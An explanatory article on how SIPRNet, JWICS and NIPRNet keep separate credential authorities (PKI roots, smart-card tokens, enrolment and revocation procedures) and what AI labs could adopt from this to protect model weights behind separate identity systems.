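# Separate credential systems on classified US government networks and what AI labs can adopt from them

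## What are SIPRNet and JWICS, and why do they have their own credentials?

SIPRNet and JWICS are US government computer networks for classified information. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries information classified up to Secret, the level for material whose release could seriously damage national security. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries Top Secret material and compartmented intelligence, which only people admitted to a particular compartment may read. The military does its unclassified work on a third network, NIPRNet. Someone who uses all three needs a separate login for each. A different authority issues each login, so a stolen NIPRNet login should not work on SIPRNet or JWICS.

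Commercial AI developers have a related problem. Their most valuable possession is a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and their staff mostly use one corporate login for everything they work on. To judge whether the government's arrangement would help them, we first need to understand what it is and which part of it provides the protection.

### The three networks

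NIPRNet carries traffic such as email, logistics and personnel business, and it has controlled gateways to the public internet. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs it along with the Pentagon's other shared networks. *Scaling the Defense Frontier*, a profile of DISA from the military communications association AFCEA, reports more than 4 million users for the whole network DISA manages, not just NIPRNet.

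DISA also runs SIPRNet, which the Pentagon built in the mid-1990s. In their *Joint Statement for the Record* (2011) to a Senate committee, Teresa Takai, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, and Thomas Ferguson, a senior intelligence official there, described it as a classified internet. Each base or headquarters has its own local network, decides which of its files other sites may see, and puts most of those on searchable web pages. SIPRNet carries command and control, mission planning and intelligence traffic. Every user needs a Secret clearance, the government's decision after investigation that a person may see material at that level. In 2011 SIPRNet connected about 2,000 military locations and had between 400,000 and 500,000 Defense Department users. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, gave a matching figure, also old, of about 500,000 people due to receive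 SIPRNet login cards.

JWICS belongs to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). It began in the 1990s as a secure video link between the agency's headquarters and the Pentagon, and later added email and data. The exact number of users doesn't seem to be public. Albon (2022), in *DIA awards contract to modernize secretive IT network to unnamed firm*, reported more than 200,000, citing DIA's chief information officer, Doug Cossa. A year later, Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Cossa as saying "over a million users". The trade publication MeriTalk has since reported "hundreds of thousands". A fivefold rise in one year is hard to believe. Cossa may have counted people the first time and accounts the second, but neither report explains the difference. It is safe to say only that JWICS has at least a couple of hundred thousand users.

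Keeping the networks separate is inconvenient for users. Suzanne White, then DIA's deputy director, said in 2019 that people had come to treat JWICS as their daily system. The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh* explains that some users would rather do everything on JWICS than switch back and forth to SIPRNet.

### Why SIPRNet did not simply accept the cards people already had

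For its first decade and a half, SIPRNet was a separate network with ordinary passwords. Then in 2010 WikiLeaks published hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents. Takai and Ferguson told the senators that one major cause was that so much data on the network had little or no access control. The controls that did exist were mostly passwords. Managing thousands of passwords took a great deal of labour, and it was hard to work out who should have access to what. The Pentagon's remedy was a smart card for every SIPRNet user. The Committee on National Security Systems, the interagency body that sets security rules for these networks, had laid the groundwork before the leaks by approving its first policy for Secret-level certificates in July 2009.

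By then military staff already carried a smart card, the Common Access Card (CAC), for NIPRNet. SIPRNet could in principle have accepted it, but the rules didn't allow this. The Committee on National Security Systems' *Instruction for National Security Systems Public Key Infrastructure X.509 Certificate Policy* requires networks at the Secret level to get their certificates from a dedicated public key infrastructure (PKI), which is the set of authorities, rules and machines that issues, checks and cancels digital certificates. This dedicated system, the NSS PKI, sits between the unclassified federal PKI and a third one for Top Secret intelligence networks.

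The reason for such a rule is security. NIPRNet connects to the internet, so foreign intelligence services attack it constantly. If SIPRNet trusted the authority that issues NIPRNet logins, anyone who broke into that authority could create logins for the Secret network as well.

A separate credential does not require a separate card. The Air Force PKI System Program Office told users in *SIPRNet Hardware Token Frequently Asked Questions* (2011) that the Pentagon's requirements listed a single card for both networks as an objective. Industry could not yet supply one that kept the two sides properly separated at an affordable price. The second card was therefore partly a result of what was on the market, while the second issuing authority was deliberate. Pentagon policy has since moved further toward separating the credential from the card. A recent memorandum treats the certificate as the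 login and the card as only its container, according to Federal News Network's *DoD memo's use cases clarify mission impact of new policies* (2026).

### How a certificate login works

The Department of Defense makes approved certificates the first choice for logging in on both its unclassified and Secret networks, with other methods as a fallback. Certificates rely on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures, which anyone with the public key can check. The public key can be shared with anyone because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. A certificate is a record that ties a public key to a named person, role or machine, and it is signed by a system called a certification authority, or CA.

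On SIPRNet, the private key for logging in is stored on the chip of the second card, which the military calls the SIPRNet token. A login works roughly as follows.

1. The user puts the token into a reader and types a PIN of 8 to 16 digits. The chip checks the PIN itself. No database on the network holds a copy, and five wrong attempts in a row lock the token.
2. The user's computer sends the certificate to the server. The certificate is no secret, so it proves nothing yet.
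3. The server sends back a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the challenge with the private key and hands back only the signature. The key does not leave the chip.
5. The server checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. A match means that the right chip, unlocked with the right PIN, is answering now. A recording of yesterday's login is worthless, because yesterday's challenge was different.
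6. The server checks who signed the certificate. One CA vouches for the user, a higher CA may vouch for that one, and the chain must end at a root CA that the server's administrators have chosen in advance to trust.
7. The server checks for revocation, the cancelling of a certificate before it expires. It consults a published list of cancelled certificates or queries an online status service.

Some protocols have the chip sign a timestamp or a digest of the messages exchanged instead of a random number alone, but the logic is the same. The server looks up the user's account and determines what that person may open only after these checks. Servers and workstations also hold machine certificates, as DOT&E's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Increment 2* describes, so the user's computer can run the same checks on the server.

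A thief can use a stolen password from anywhere, and its owner may well have reused it on other systems. A token's key resists copying, and a stolen token becomes useless once the owner reports the loss and the issuing authority revokes its certificates. An authorised user who means to leak documents will still pass all seven steps, and malicious software may too if it is running on a computer with an unlocked token in the reader.

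Step 6 enforces the separation between networks. If someone presents a NIPRNet certificate to a properly configured SIPRNet server, the signature is valid, but the login fails because the certificate chains to a root that the server does not trust for this purpose. The strength of the barrier therefore depends on a short list of trusted roots and on who can edit it.

### The four parts of an identity system

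An identity system has four parts: a directory of accounts, the credentials people use to log in (such as a card and certificate), the authority that issues those credentials, and the process for enrolling people and restoring access when they lose a credential. An organisation can separate one of these parts between two networks and still share the others, and an attacker needs only one shared part to get from one network to the other.

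SIPRNet users have separate accounts, with addresses ending in "smil.mil", and a separate token with its own issuing authority. Recovery is separate too. The Air Force PKI System Program Office warned users that the stations that reset CAC PINs do not work for SIPRNet tokens, and that anyone who forgets the token's PIN must go to an official of the Secret-level system. This closes a security hole, because an attacker could trick a help desk that can reset both credentials into resetting both.

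The split is not perfect. To enrol someone, the issuing official draws the person's details from a secure version of the military's general personnel database. Under the Department of Defense's *Implementation of Enterprise Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (2025), the Defense Manpower Data Center, which keeps those personnel records, supplies identity proofing and credential issuance for the Secret network. Some common source of facts about who works for the military is probably unavoidable, but it means that a fake identity planted in the shared records could appear on both sides.

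### What goes wrong with one shared login

Most companies deliberately join all four parts through single sign-on. Staff log in once to an identity provider, a service that verifies the login and then confirms the user's identity to every other system. This lets the company require a strong login in one place and cut off a departing employee's access with one change.

Suppose an AI lab keeps its email, source code and model weights behind one identity provider. An engineer logs in with a password and a hardware security key. The identity provider then sends the weight store a short signed statement that identifies her and confirms she passed the checks. The weight store verifies the signature and lets her in, without checking her security key itself.

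Suppose an attacker phishes someone on the IT team and gains administrator rights over the identity provider. He can then register his own security key on the engineer's account. If he can also reach the provider's signing key, he can sign statements himself without touching her account. Either way, the weight store receives a validly signed statement and admits him. Better security keys for the engineers would not help, because the attacker controls the system that reports whether the check succeeded.

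Suppose instead that the weight store uses a second identity system with no connection to the first. The store rejects the forged statement because it is signed by a provider the store does not trust. Resetting the engineer's corporate account doesn't help the attacker either, because the people who issue and recover credentials for the weight store never consult that account. The attacker has to start again against a different target with different administrators, and risks discovery a second time. This is the basic argument for separation, and it fails if the same administrator runs both systems from the same laptop.

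The Pentagon does not object to shared logins in principle. In its 2025 memorandum, it ordered a centrally managed identity service for all of SIPRNet, its Secret network. Systems there must join by September 2027 unless they obtain an exception. This centralizes identity inside the network while keeping the boundary around it. An attacker who captured the central service could presumably reach much of SIPRNet.

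An AI lab's model weights are files, and someone who copies all of them can run the model on other hardware, without the developer's usage limits or monitoring. The developer can't revoke the copy the way a certificate authority revokes a certificate. Leaked documents can't be recalled either, but a document leak is usually partial, while a complete copy of the weights gives away the whole model. However, SIPRNet exists to share information among hundreds of thousands of people. A weight enclave, the restricted environment in which a lab stores and uses its most valuable weights, could in principle admit far fewer, so it may be easier to staff.

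### Separate networks are one thing, separate credentials another

SIPRNet is a separate network that now also has separate credentials, but either can exist without the other. Before the tokens arrived, SIPRNet users logged in with a username and password, and they could reuse that password elsewhere. Businesses commonly have separate credentials without a separate network. Their administrators use a second account and a second security key for critical servers, but connect to them over the same office network as everyone else.

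Network isolation and separate credentials guard against different attackers. Takai and Ferguson described every SIPRNet connection as physically protected and cryptographically isolated, so a thief with a stolen token and its PIN still has to find a SIPRNet terminal to use them on. Separate credentials guard against an intruder who is already on the network, through a compromised machine or a badly configured link, and needs to log in as a user.

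SIPRNet's isolation makes it hard to tell from the government's record how much separate credentials help. If no one has ever entered SIPRNet with a stolen NIPRNet login, the reason may be mostly the network's isolation and only slightly the separate token. A lab that sells access to its models over the internet can't fully copy that isolation, because the machines that run the weights must answer outside requests. The lab could adopt separate credentials more easily, but it would have to rely on them more because its network would be less isolated.

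## How are the credentials of the three networks kept apart?

A SIPRNet server rejects a NIPRNet certificate because the certificate traces to a root authority that the server does not trust. The separation therefore depends on who runs each root, what that root may sign and which outside authorities each network accepts. Different bodies make these decisions for the unclassified, Secret and Top Secret levels, but the same two agencies do most of the daily work at the lower two levels.

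### One PKI for each level

The unclassified level has two large PKIs that accept each other's certificates. Civilian agencies follow the Federal PKI Policy Authority's *U.S. Federal PKI Common Policy Framework* (2025). The Department of Defense (DoD) runs its own PKI for NIPRNet and other unclassified military networks and puts the certificates on the CAC. The National Security Agency (NSA) operates the root CA and DISA operates the issuing CAs beneath it, under DoD's *Public Key Infrastructure and Public Key Enabling* (2023), the instruction that governs military certificates.

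Secret networks had no government-wide public key infrastructure (PKI) until 2009, though DoD and the FBI each ran their own. That year, the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) issued its *National Policy for Public Key Infrastructure in National Security Systems* (2009), which required Secret networks to use a common system, the NSS PKI, and assigned unclassified national security systems to the Federal PKI. DoD and the FBI had to move their existing systems into the new hierarchy. CNSS's *National Directive to Implement Public Key Infrastructure for the Protection of Systems* (2012) gave agencies 90 days to write a plan and two years from the opening of a shared issuing service to introduce network login with hardware tokens.

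The Office of the Director of National Intelligence manages the third PKI, for Top Secret intelligence networks, according to the Committee on National Security Systems.

| PKI | Where its certificates work | Who runs the root | Who runs the issuing CAs | Who sets the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoD unclassified PKI | NIPRNet and other unclassified military networks | NSA | DISA | DoD's chief information officer |
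| NSS PKI | SIPRNet and other Secret networks | NSA | DISA for the military and for agencies that buy the service; other agencies may run their own | Director of the NSA, advised by member agencies |
| Intelligence community PKI | Top Secret intelligence networks | Not stated by CNSS or DoD | Not stated by CNSS or DoD | Office of the Director of National Intelligence |

Security was only part of the motive for the Secret-level PKI. The committee described it as a way to close a gap, since the Secret level, unlike the levels above and below it, had no one in charge of certificates. The committee also wanted agencies to be able to verify each other's users. An FBI analyst and an Air Force planner now hold certificates that lead to the same root, so the reform connected agencies within the Secret level while keeping that level separate from the others. However, anyone who gained control of the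 Secret root could impersonate users at many agencies at once.

The committee has since replaced both documents, the policy in December 2017 and the directive in January 2019. The main rule is still in place, since DoD cites the newer policy for it. The technical details below come from the October 2014 edition of the committee's certificate policy, and some of its numbers may have changed.

### Inside the Secret hierarchy

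The NSS PKI is a tree with a single root CA at the top. The root signs certificates for the CAs below it, for its own staff and equipment, and for outside PKIs that the director of the NSA has approved, but not for ordinary users. Intermediate CAs, where they exist, sign certificates for other CAs. At the bottom, subordinate CAs issue certificates to people, roles and machines.

An agency can run its own subordinate CA or buy certificates from a common service provider, a shared service that DISA operates for a fee. An agency that runs its own CA must write a detailed statement of how the CA operates, have the NSA's director approve it and pass an audit before issuing any certificates. The shared service saves smaller agencies most of this work.

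Several safeguards limit whom a careless or compromised CA can vouch for. First, when one CA authorises another, it must restrict the names that the new CA may put in certificates at least as tightly as its own certificates are restricted. If the receiving server's software enforces these restrictions, a CA that one agency runs for its own staff can't issue a working certificate in the name of another agency's official.

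Certificates also carry a policy identifier, a registered number that shows which set of rules the issuer followed. The 2014 policy defines seven identifiers. One is for certificates whose private key is on approved hardware, one is for those whose key is stored in software, three are for different kinds of machine, and two are for outside PKIs that do not meet every American requirement. A server can read the identifier and reject certificates that fall below the standard it requires.

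The committee forbids waivers. If an agency wants to operate differently, the authorities must find its practice acceptable under an existing identifier, change the policy for everyone, or create a new identifier for the non-standard practice. This is unusually strict, and I think it is one of the better ideas in the policy because it makes exceptions visible in the certificate itself. In most organisations, an exception is recorded only in an email, so the systems that rely on the credential have no record of it.

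### After a key theft

If someone steals the key of an intermediate or subordinate CA, the CA above it revokes its certificate and must publish the revocation within 18 hours of learning of the theft. Every user under the revoked CA then needs a new certificate. No authority above the root can revoke it, so if the root's key were stolen, the NSA's director would have six hours to start telling every agency and partner to delete the root from their systems' lists of trusted authorities. The NSA would then create a new root and sign new certificates for the CAs beneath it. NIPRNet users could keep logging in throughout, because their certificates don't depend on that root.

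Ordinary revocations take time to spread too. After someone reports a user key stolen, the CA has up to six hours to publish a new list of cancelled certificates. The central repository then has up to six hours to collect the list, and each agency must refresh its own copy at least every six hours. If every step took the full six hours, some servers would keep accepting the stolen credential for about 18 hours. Servers that query an online status service may receive the revocation sooner.

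### Who may vouch for a SIPRNet user

DoD accepts certificates from many outsiders on NIPRNet. Large defence contractors can run PKIs for their own staff, and specialist firms can issue credentials to companies that don't want to run one. An outside issuer must show that its policies match federal or military standards, and some part of DoD must have a reason to want its certificates. The issuer then goes through technical tests and a risk review, and signs an agreement. Commercial signatories must also report any impending sale of the company, presumably because the buyer would gain the power to create logins that the military accepts. The revision log of a 2014 DoD list of approved outside PKIs includes the weapons maker Raytheon and Exostar, which provides identity services to the aerospace industry.

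DoD prohibits using approved unclassified partner PKIs to authenticate anyone to classified networks, and it does not accept contractors' own PKIs on SIPRNet, the Secret-level network. A contractor's employees must use certificates from DoD's part of the NSS PKI even when they connect to SIPRNet from the company's building. A Raytheon engineer could log in to a NIPRNet site with a certificate from her employer but would need a government-issued one for SIPRNet.

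The difference makes sense given the risk. A company that runs a CA, or an intruder who takes it over, can create a login under any name the CA is allowed to certify. DoD accepts this risk on its unclassified network because it makes doing business with suppliers easier. On SIPRNet, DoD alone issues logins for contractors, even though this requires extra enrolment work.

The Committee on National Security Systems also restricts NSS certificates to protecting information inside Secret networks, so users can't use their Secret token for everything. Without that rule, people would regularly put their Secret tokens into internet-connected computers and type their PINs there, where malware could record the PINs.

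All of these are instructions to people, and they work only if each server's administrator keeps the wrong roots off the server's trusted list. The server cannot independently detect that a root belongs to the unclassified system.

### Exceptions for allies, coalitions and local networks

The United States shares Secret information with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, whose forces issue their own credentials. DoD accepts these through cross-certification. Each country compares its certificate policy with a common allied standard and identifies where it falls short. DoD then tests whether the systems work together, consults the Joint Staff and signs an agreement. After that, the American side can issue a cross-certificate, a signed record accepting the ally's CA.

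Suppose an Australian officer presents her certificate to a SIPRNet server that accepts allied users. The server follows the chain from her certificate up to an Australian CA, then through the cross-certificate to the NSS root, which it already trusts, so administrators don't need to install an Australian root. If Australia's system were compromised, the American authorities could cut off the whole chain by revoking the cross-certificate, which would take effect as servers picked up the revocation.

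Cross-certification establishes only who the officer is, so DoD still has to decide which files it will release to Australia. But cross-certification makes SIPRNet depend in part on the security of certificate authorities that the United States doesn't control. The policy identifiers help manage this risk, because a partner that doesn't meet the full American rules gets a "peer" identifier, and the agreement must list the differences.

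Some allied personnel can hold American credentials instead. DoD may issue NSS tokens to officers from the four countries who serve with American units under its personnel exchange programme. The tokens are for use on systems whose contents DoD can release to those countries. DoD may not issue them to foreign liaison officers, probably because a liaison officer represents a foreign government, whereas an exchange officer fills a post in an American unit.

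NATO and other foreign governments can apply to have their Secret-level PKIs approved under a similar process, and each needs an American sponsor. DoD also mentions commercial Secret-level PKIs as possible applicants, which seems to conflict with its outright ban on contractor PKIs. Most likely, such a PKI could be used on other Secret networks or at a gateway, but not on SIPRNet itself.

For wider coalitions, the military instead created a separate PKI. The U.S. Coalition PKI issues credentials for networks that American forces share with partners, and the Air Force runs its root on the military's behalf. Its certificates work only on those networks, and DoD forbids using them for NIPRNet or SIPRNet. A coalition may include countries that the United States trusts for one operation but not in general, and a separate root lets it work with them without adding their users to the permanent Secret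 system. Americans who work on both systems need another set of cards and accounts.

The last exception covers small internal CAs that the Pentagon calls "only locally trusted", which some military organisations run to identify their own servers and devices. Such a CA may not issue credentials to people, and its certificates may work only on the local network where it operates. On the Secret side, it must also comply with the committee's 2019 directive. The NSA's director can approve an agency's internal Secret PKI that fits none of these categories.

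The 2012 version of that directive was stricter about closed networks, which have no connection to other agencies. CNSS wanted even these to use the NSS PKI, and an agency that preferred its own had to show a compelling need, a reasonable cost and no harm to future connections. The committee evidently worried about a return to the old patchwork of agency systems. A local CA does have one security advantage, since its key would be useless to a thief on any other network.

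### What is public about JWICS credentials

JWICS falls outside all these rules. CNSS limited its policy to Secret and unclassified systems, and says in its later documents that they do not change the powers of the Director of National Intelligence. DoD also excludes systems that handle compartmented intelligence, leaving them to the director's authority under Executive Order 12333, which sets out the powers of the intelligence agencies.

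DoD's certificate rules do not apply to JWICS, even though the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, is part of DoD. This seems to be because the rules depend on what information a network carries rather than who owns it. Compartmented intelligence comes from many agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence sets the terms on which they share it. Special access programmes, the military's most restricted projects, are also exempt and have their own chief information officer.

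JWICS credentials are formally more separate from SIPRNet's than SIPRNet's are from NIPRNet's. The lower two networks have different policy authorities but the same root operator and largely the same issuing agency, while the Top Secret PKI has a manager outside DoD. Its day-to-day operators may be less separate from those of the lower two, since the NSA is an intelligence agency and could well help run it. DoD's PKI office also has to coordinate with the intelligence community's PKI manager.

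The committee's and DoD's documents name the manager of the Top Secret PKI, but they don't specify whether JWICS users log in with a smart card, a certificate stored in software or a password. Nor do they cover whether JWICS requires a second factor, how long its certificates last, or how the Defense Intelligence Agency and the director's office divide control over accounts. Without these details, there is no basis for assuming that JWICS works like SIPRNet with a different card, or for judging whether its logins are weak or strong. SIPRNet is therefore the better case to learn from.

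### Separate authorities for a single connection

The same principle appears on a much smaller scale when an agency sends Secret data across a network it doesn't trust, such as the internet. One method, which the NSA uses in its programme for building classified links from commercial products, is to encrypt the data twice by running one encrypted tunnel inside another. An attacker has to break both to read the data.

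Two layers give little extra protection if the same certificate authority (CA) issues credentials for both, because an attacker who took over that CA could impersonate the equipment at each layer. The Committee on National Security Systems therefore has a special certificate for the edge device, the machine that connects the Secret network to the unprotected one. The committee also requires the outer tunnel's certificates and keys to be cryptographically separate from every other certificate on the network. The edge device must keep its key in approved hardware, and its certificate lasts 14 months, compared with three years for an ordinary machine. The edge device is the equipment most exposed to outside attack, so the shorter certificate life and separate key limit what a thief could do with it.

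While such a device is being set up, the person responsible for it may have no access to the Secret network. The committee therefore lets him prove his identity at first with an unclassified credential, provided the official handling the request confirms that he also has a Secret account and certificate. To complete the process, he must then prove that he holds the Secret certificate.

### What the unclassified and Secret systems share

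The unclassified and Secret PKIs have different roots, but largely the same organisations run both. The NSA operates both roots, and DISA operates most of the issuing CAs. One programme office manages both systems; the NSA appoints its director and DISA appoints the deputy. DISA also audits the offices that register users for each system. DOT&E assesses the SIPRNet token system, NIPRNet's alternate cards and the machine certificate system as a single programme.

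Common management does not by itself make a key stolen from one network work on the other. Even the unclassified root's key would not work on SIPRNet, because servers there don't trust that root. A hacker on NIPRNet also could not simply reach the Secret CAs, because those machines count as classified equipment and sit on internal networks behind their own defences. An attacker who broke into a DISA administrator's unclassified computer might learn names, schedules and procedures for both systems that would help him plan an attack, but he could not sign a Secret certificate from there.

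A corrupt insider is a more serious possibility. The committee requires two people for physical access to CA equipment and for any use of a CA's signing key, so one disloyal employee shouldn't be able to issue certificates freely. But the combinations of roles it forbids don't include a second job on the unclassified PKI. If the same small group looked after both systems, two of them acting together could damage both.

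Shared suppliers create a different risk. If both networks used cards with the same chip, a flaw in how that chip generates keys could weaken both sets of credentials. An attacker still couldn't use one network's card on the other, but would need only one technique to defeat both. The NSA must approve the hardware that holds keys on Secret networks, which should catch some faults. The committee also tells agencies to buy CA equipment in ways that make tampering harder, such as choosing units at random when they buy.

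DISA may well house both systems in some of the same data centres. A fire or power failure could then interrupt both, although the policy calls for backups at another site. Sharing a building would give a thief only limited help, since he would still have to get past the two-person locks on the Secret equipment.

The shared personnel records are a more promising route for an attacker. The main database is the Defense Enrollment Eligibility Reporting System (DEERS), and SIPRNet enrolment relies on its secure version. Adding a fake person to these records would not be enough to get a certificate, because the Committee on National Security Systems requires officials to confirm citizenship, a current Secret clearance and an account on a Secret system before they issue one.

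Impersonating a real person might work better. The committee accepts a valid federal identity card as sufficient proof of identity, and the CAC is the military's version of that card. If an attacker gained control of the system that issues CACs, they could produce a genuine card with a cleared colonel's name and an accomplice's photograph. The checks for a clearance and an account would both pass, because the colonel has both. An electronic check of the card might also pass, because the official system issued it. These checks would miss the accomplice because they all concern the name, and only the card connects that name to a face.

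The accomplice would still have to appear in person before an official who might know the colonel, and then find a SIPRNet terminal. That turns a remote attack into a physical one with a high chance of arrest, which is one of the main purposes of in-person enrolment. Even so, the two systems are less independent at enrolment than at login. A company that issued a second credential to anyone who showed the first one over a video call would have the same weakness, and the attacker would not have to appear in person.

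The lists of trusted authorities are the other place where a compromise could spread from one network to another. DISA runs a directory service that supplies CA certificates and revocation lists for both PKIs. An attacker who controlled this service could not forge a revocation list, because the CA signs each one, but might withhold a new list so that servers accepted a stolen credential for longer.

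Replacing a trusted root would be worse, because a root certificate is signed only by itself and can't be verified against a higher certificate. DoD has DISA post the certificates of approved partners in an online repository, and administrators can establish trust with most partners by downloading them. The repository covers partners at both the unclassified and Secret levels, and DoD gives an ordinary internet address for it. If an attacker swapped a file there and an administrator carried it over to SIPRNet without checking it, the Secret network would accept logins created by the attacker. The committee partly anticipates this danger by requiring secure distribution of root keys and having the PKI's governing body keep a list of approved roots and send it to agencies securely. An administrator who compares each new root with that list would catch the substitution.

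## How does a person get, use and give up a SIPRNet token?

The CA is a machine that signs SIPRNet certificates when authorised officials tell it to, without checking the user's identity itself. Whether the person holding a token is the one named in its certificate therefore depends on the officials who hand tokens out and on what happens to each token afterwards.

Suppose an airman named Diaz joins a mission-planning unit at a new base. She is a US citizen with a Secret clearance and a CAC, and she needs SIPRNet for her job. The Department of the Air Force's *Identity, Credential and Access Management (ICAM)* (2021), the service's manual on logins, and the certificate policy of the Committee on National Security Systems describe most of the procedure she follows. Some practical details date from 2011, when the Air Force introduced the tokens, and the equipment has probably changed since.

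### Who handles the request

Central officers called registration authorities (RAs) run the Air Force's registration programme. They approve the appointment of the people who issue tokens and manage revocations. Local registration authorities (LRAs) issue most of the tokens. Every base needs at least two LRAs, normally in its communications unit, and they serve the whole base and any outlying units it supports. Each LRA has a workstation for requesting certificates from the CA. According to the Air Force's *Network Access Made Easy and Secure with the New SIPRNet Hardware Token* (2011), a new LRA needed a letter of appointment, an affidavit, security vetting and on-site training.

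When users work too far away to visit an LRA, the LRA can ask a commander to appoint a trusted agent for them. The trusted agent checks their identities in person and forwards the results, but cannot make the CA issue anything.

### The account comes before the token

Diaz first fills in a System Authorization Access Request form and signs it digitally, presumably with her CAC, since she has no SIPRNet token yet. A government sponsor then confirms that her job requires the access and signs too. This guards against people who hold a clearance but don't need the network for their work. Next, the security manager checks her clearance and background investigation and signs if they are in order. This step would catch an applicant who lied about having a clearance. The form goes to the staff who create accounts only after all three have signed.

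If Diaz signed with her CAC, she used an unclassified credential to request access to the Secret network. An attacker who had her CAC and its PIN could submit a request in her name, but the sponsor and the security manager would still have to sign it, and he couldn't use the resulting account without collecting a token in person.

An LRA may issue a token only to someone who already has an account on a Secret system, and the Department of the Air Force requires users to obtain a token before it grants them access. Diaz's account therefore exists for a while before anyone can use it. Because a working login needs both an account and a token, neither a corrupt account administrator nor a corrupt LRA can create one alone for an invented user. This safeguard works only if different people do the two jobs. The committee bars LRAs from duties that conflict with the role, but it doesn't name account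 administration as one of them.

The Pentagon's under secretary for personnel must also approve everyone who receives a token. Because there are hundreds of thousands of users, that office presumably approves categories of people rather than individuals like Diaz.

### The face-to-face check

Diaz now visits the LRA, who calls up her details from the secure version of the military personnel database instead of typing them in. This makes it harder for him to enrol someone who doesn't exist and prevents a typing mistake from putting the wrong name in a certificate. Each CA must also keep names unique among its past and present users. Otherwise a new John Smith might get access that a server still reserves for an earlier one.

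The LRA then has to confirm that the woman in front of him is the person in the record. Her CAC is enough to prove this. Someone without a CAC can bring two documents from the list that US employers use to check whether a new hire may work, and at least one must be a government photo ID. The LRA examines the document for signs of alteration and verifies it electronically if the issuer offers that. He confirms her citizenship and looks up her clearance again, normally in a security database, so a forged signature on the access form would not get an uncleared person through. Finally, he signs a declaration that he has checked all this, so investigators will know who made the checks if Diaz turns out to be an impostor.

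The CA must issue the certificate within 30 days of this meeting. If it misses that deadline, the LRA has to confirm her identity again. The limit stops someone else from using an old approval.

### Setting the PIN and logging in

The LRA gives Diaz a token and a one-time password and sends her to a kiosk, a workstation set aside for enrolment, where she completes the enrolment and chooses her PIN. The one-time password presumably ties her session at the kiosk to the request the LRA has just approved, so that no one else can collect her certificates.

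It matters that she chooses the PIN herself, because an LRA who knew it and briefly had the token could log in as her. She could also deny responsibility for anything done with her token by pointing out that he knew the PIN too. The committee tells users to avoid birthdays, repeated digits and other guessable numbers. They should memorise the PIN, and anyone who writes it down must protect the paper as classified material and keep it away from the token.

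The finished token holds three certificates, according to the Air Force PKI System Program Office. Diaz uses one to log in, one to sign email and one to receive encrypted email. The CA's operators keep a copy of the private key for the encryption certificate, because otherwise a broken chip would make her old encrypted email unreadable. They are not allowed to keep copies of the other two keys, so nobody else can log in or sign as her. If a supervisor or a counterintelligence agent wants her encryption key, two officials must handle the request together, and they don't have to tell her.

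Before the certificates become usable, Diaz signs a form accepting responsibility for them and acknowledges that she has received the token. If the acknowledgement doesn't arrive within a set time, the issuing officials must revoke the certificates. This is mostly a precaution for tokens sent by post, which a thief might intercept.

For her first login, Diaz puts the token in the reader on a SIPRNet workstation and enters the PIN. An administrator has already linked her account to an identifier in her certificate. The Department of the Air Force advises administrators to copy the identifier from the token with an automated tool, because a typing error could give the wrong person access to the account.

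The administrator also has to disable password login. During the 2011 trial of the tokens, the Air Force set accounts to accept either a token or a password, so that people outside the trial could keep working. A thief could still get into such an account with a stolen password. Administrators could prevent this by requiring the token at the workstation, or by turning an account setting on and then off again, which replaced the user's password with 256 characters that she didn't know. A company that introduces security keys but still accepts passwords has the same weakness.

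### Why a trusted agent may not approve a certificate

Now suppose Diaz works at a small radar site hours from the nearest LRA. A trusted agent there can inspect her documents, confirm her details and sign the declaration, but only an LRA can approve the request. The agent then sends the information to an LRA, who must check that it came from him, that he is authorised to send it and that nobody altered it on the way.

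The roles are split because trusted agents work in many scattered places, receive less training than LRAs and may do the job only occasionally. If trusted agents could approve certificates, one bribed or careless person in any remote office could create a login for the Secret network. With the split, a trusted agent who invents a user must also deceive an LRA, who can look for a matching personnel record, clearance and account.

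But the LRA can't see the applicant's face, so a corrupt trusted agent could vouch for an accomplice under the name of a real, cleared colleague, and the LRA's records would all match. If officials later remove a trusted agent for negligence, or if someone steals his signing key, the committee requires them to revoke the certificates he helped to issue, apart from any that clearly predate the problem.

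Delivering the token created another weakness. The remote procedure that the Air Force PKI System Program Office described in 2011 could take ten working days or more. The LRA made the token, shipped it to the trusted agent and sent him the initial PIN by encrypted email. The user had to change the PIN on receipt, but until the handover the trusted agent had both the token and its PIN and could have logged in as the user. The committee's 2014 policy forbids a trusted agent from ever holding both the private key and the PIN for someone else's certificate.

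Under an Air Force arrangement in place by 2021, the LRA instead sends the trusted agent certificate registration instructions, which he uses at his own token-management workstation to produce the token. The instructions presumably cover one named person, so the agent can't make a token for anyone the LRA hasn't approved. If the user is present and chooses her own PIN, the agent never needs to know it.

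An LRA faces no comparable check. The committee's two-person rule protects a CA's signing key, but it doesn't cover issuing an ordinary user's certificate. The LRA who meets Diaz can examine her documents, approve her request and hand over the token alone. A dishonest LRA could therefore give an accomplice a token in a real account holder's name. Each base must have at least two LRAs, but they don't have to countersign each other's work, so the rule seems to be meant to keep the service available.

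LRAs must use a separate credential and a dedicated account for this work, which makes it harder for malware on an office computer to issue tokens in their name. They also face a yearly audit, but the Department of the Air Force accepts a self-assessment checklist signed by the LRA's commander as that audit. Self-assessment might help an honest LRA find his own mistakes, but it doesn't guard against a dishonest one, who will tick the boxes regardless. Approval by a single LRA is probably the weakest step in enrolment, and an organisation with few users could easily fix it by requiring a second approver.

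### Keeping the token safe

Diaz must keep the token in sight while she is using it and carry it or lock it up when she isn't. She may not lend it to anyone or leave it in the reader when she steps away. Sharing the PIN is itself a security incident.

The token counts as Secret only while it is in a SIPRNet reader and unlocked. The National Security Agency (NSA) judged the chip secure enough to be unclassified the rest of the time, so Diaz can take it home or carry it on a deployment without a safe. This made the tokens far more practical, but it also means that their protection depends on users' habits.

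If the token leaves her control, even briefly, she must hand it to the LRA, even if she gets it back, because someone may have used it in the meantime. For example, a colleague who had watched her type the PIN could take the token for five minutes, log in, and return it before she noticed. For the same reason, anyone who finds a token must give it to an LRA and not to its owner, even if they know who that is.

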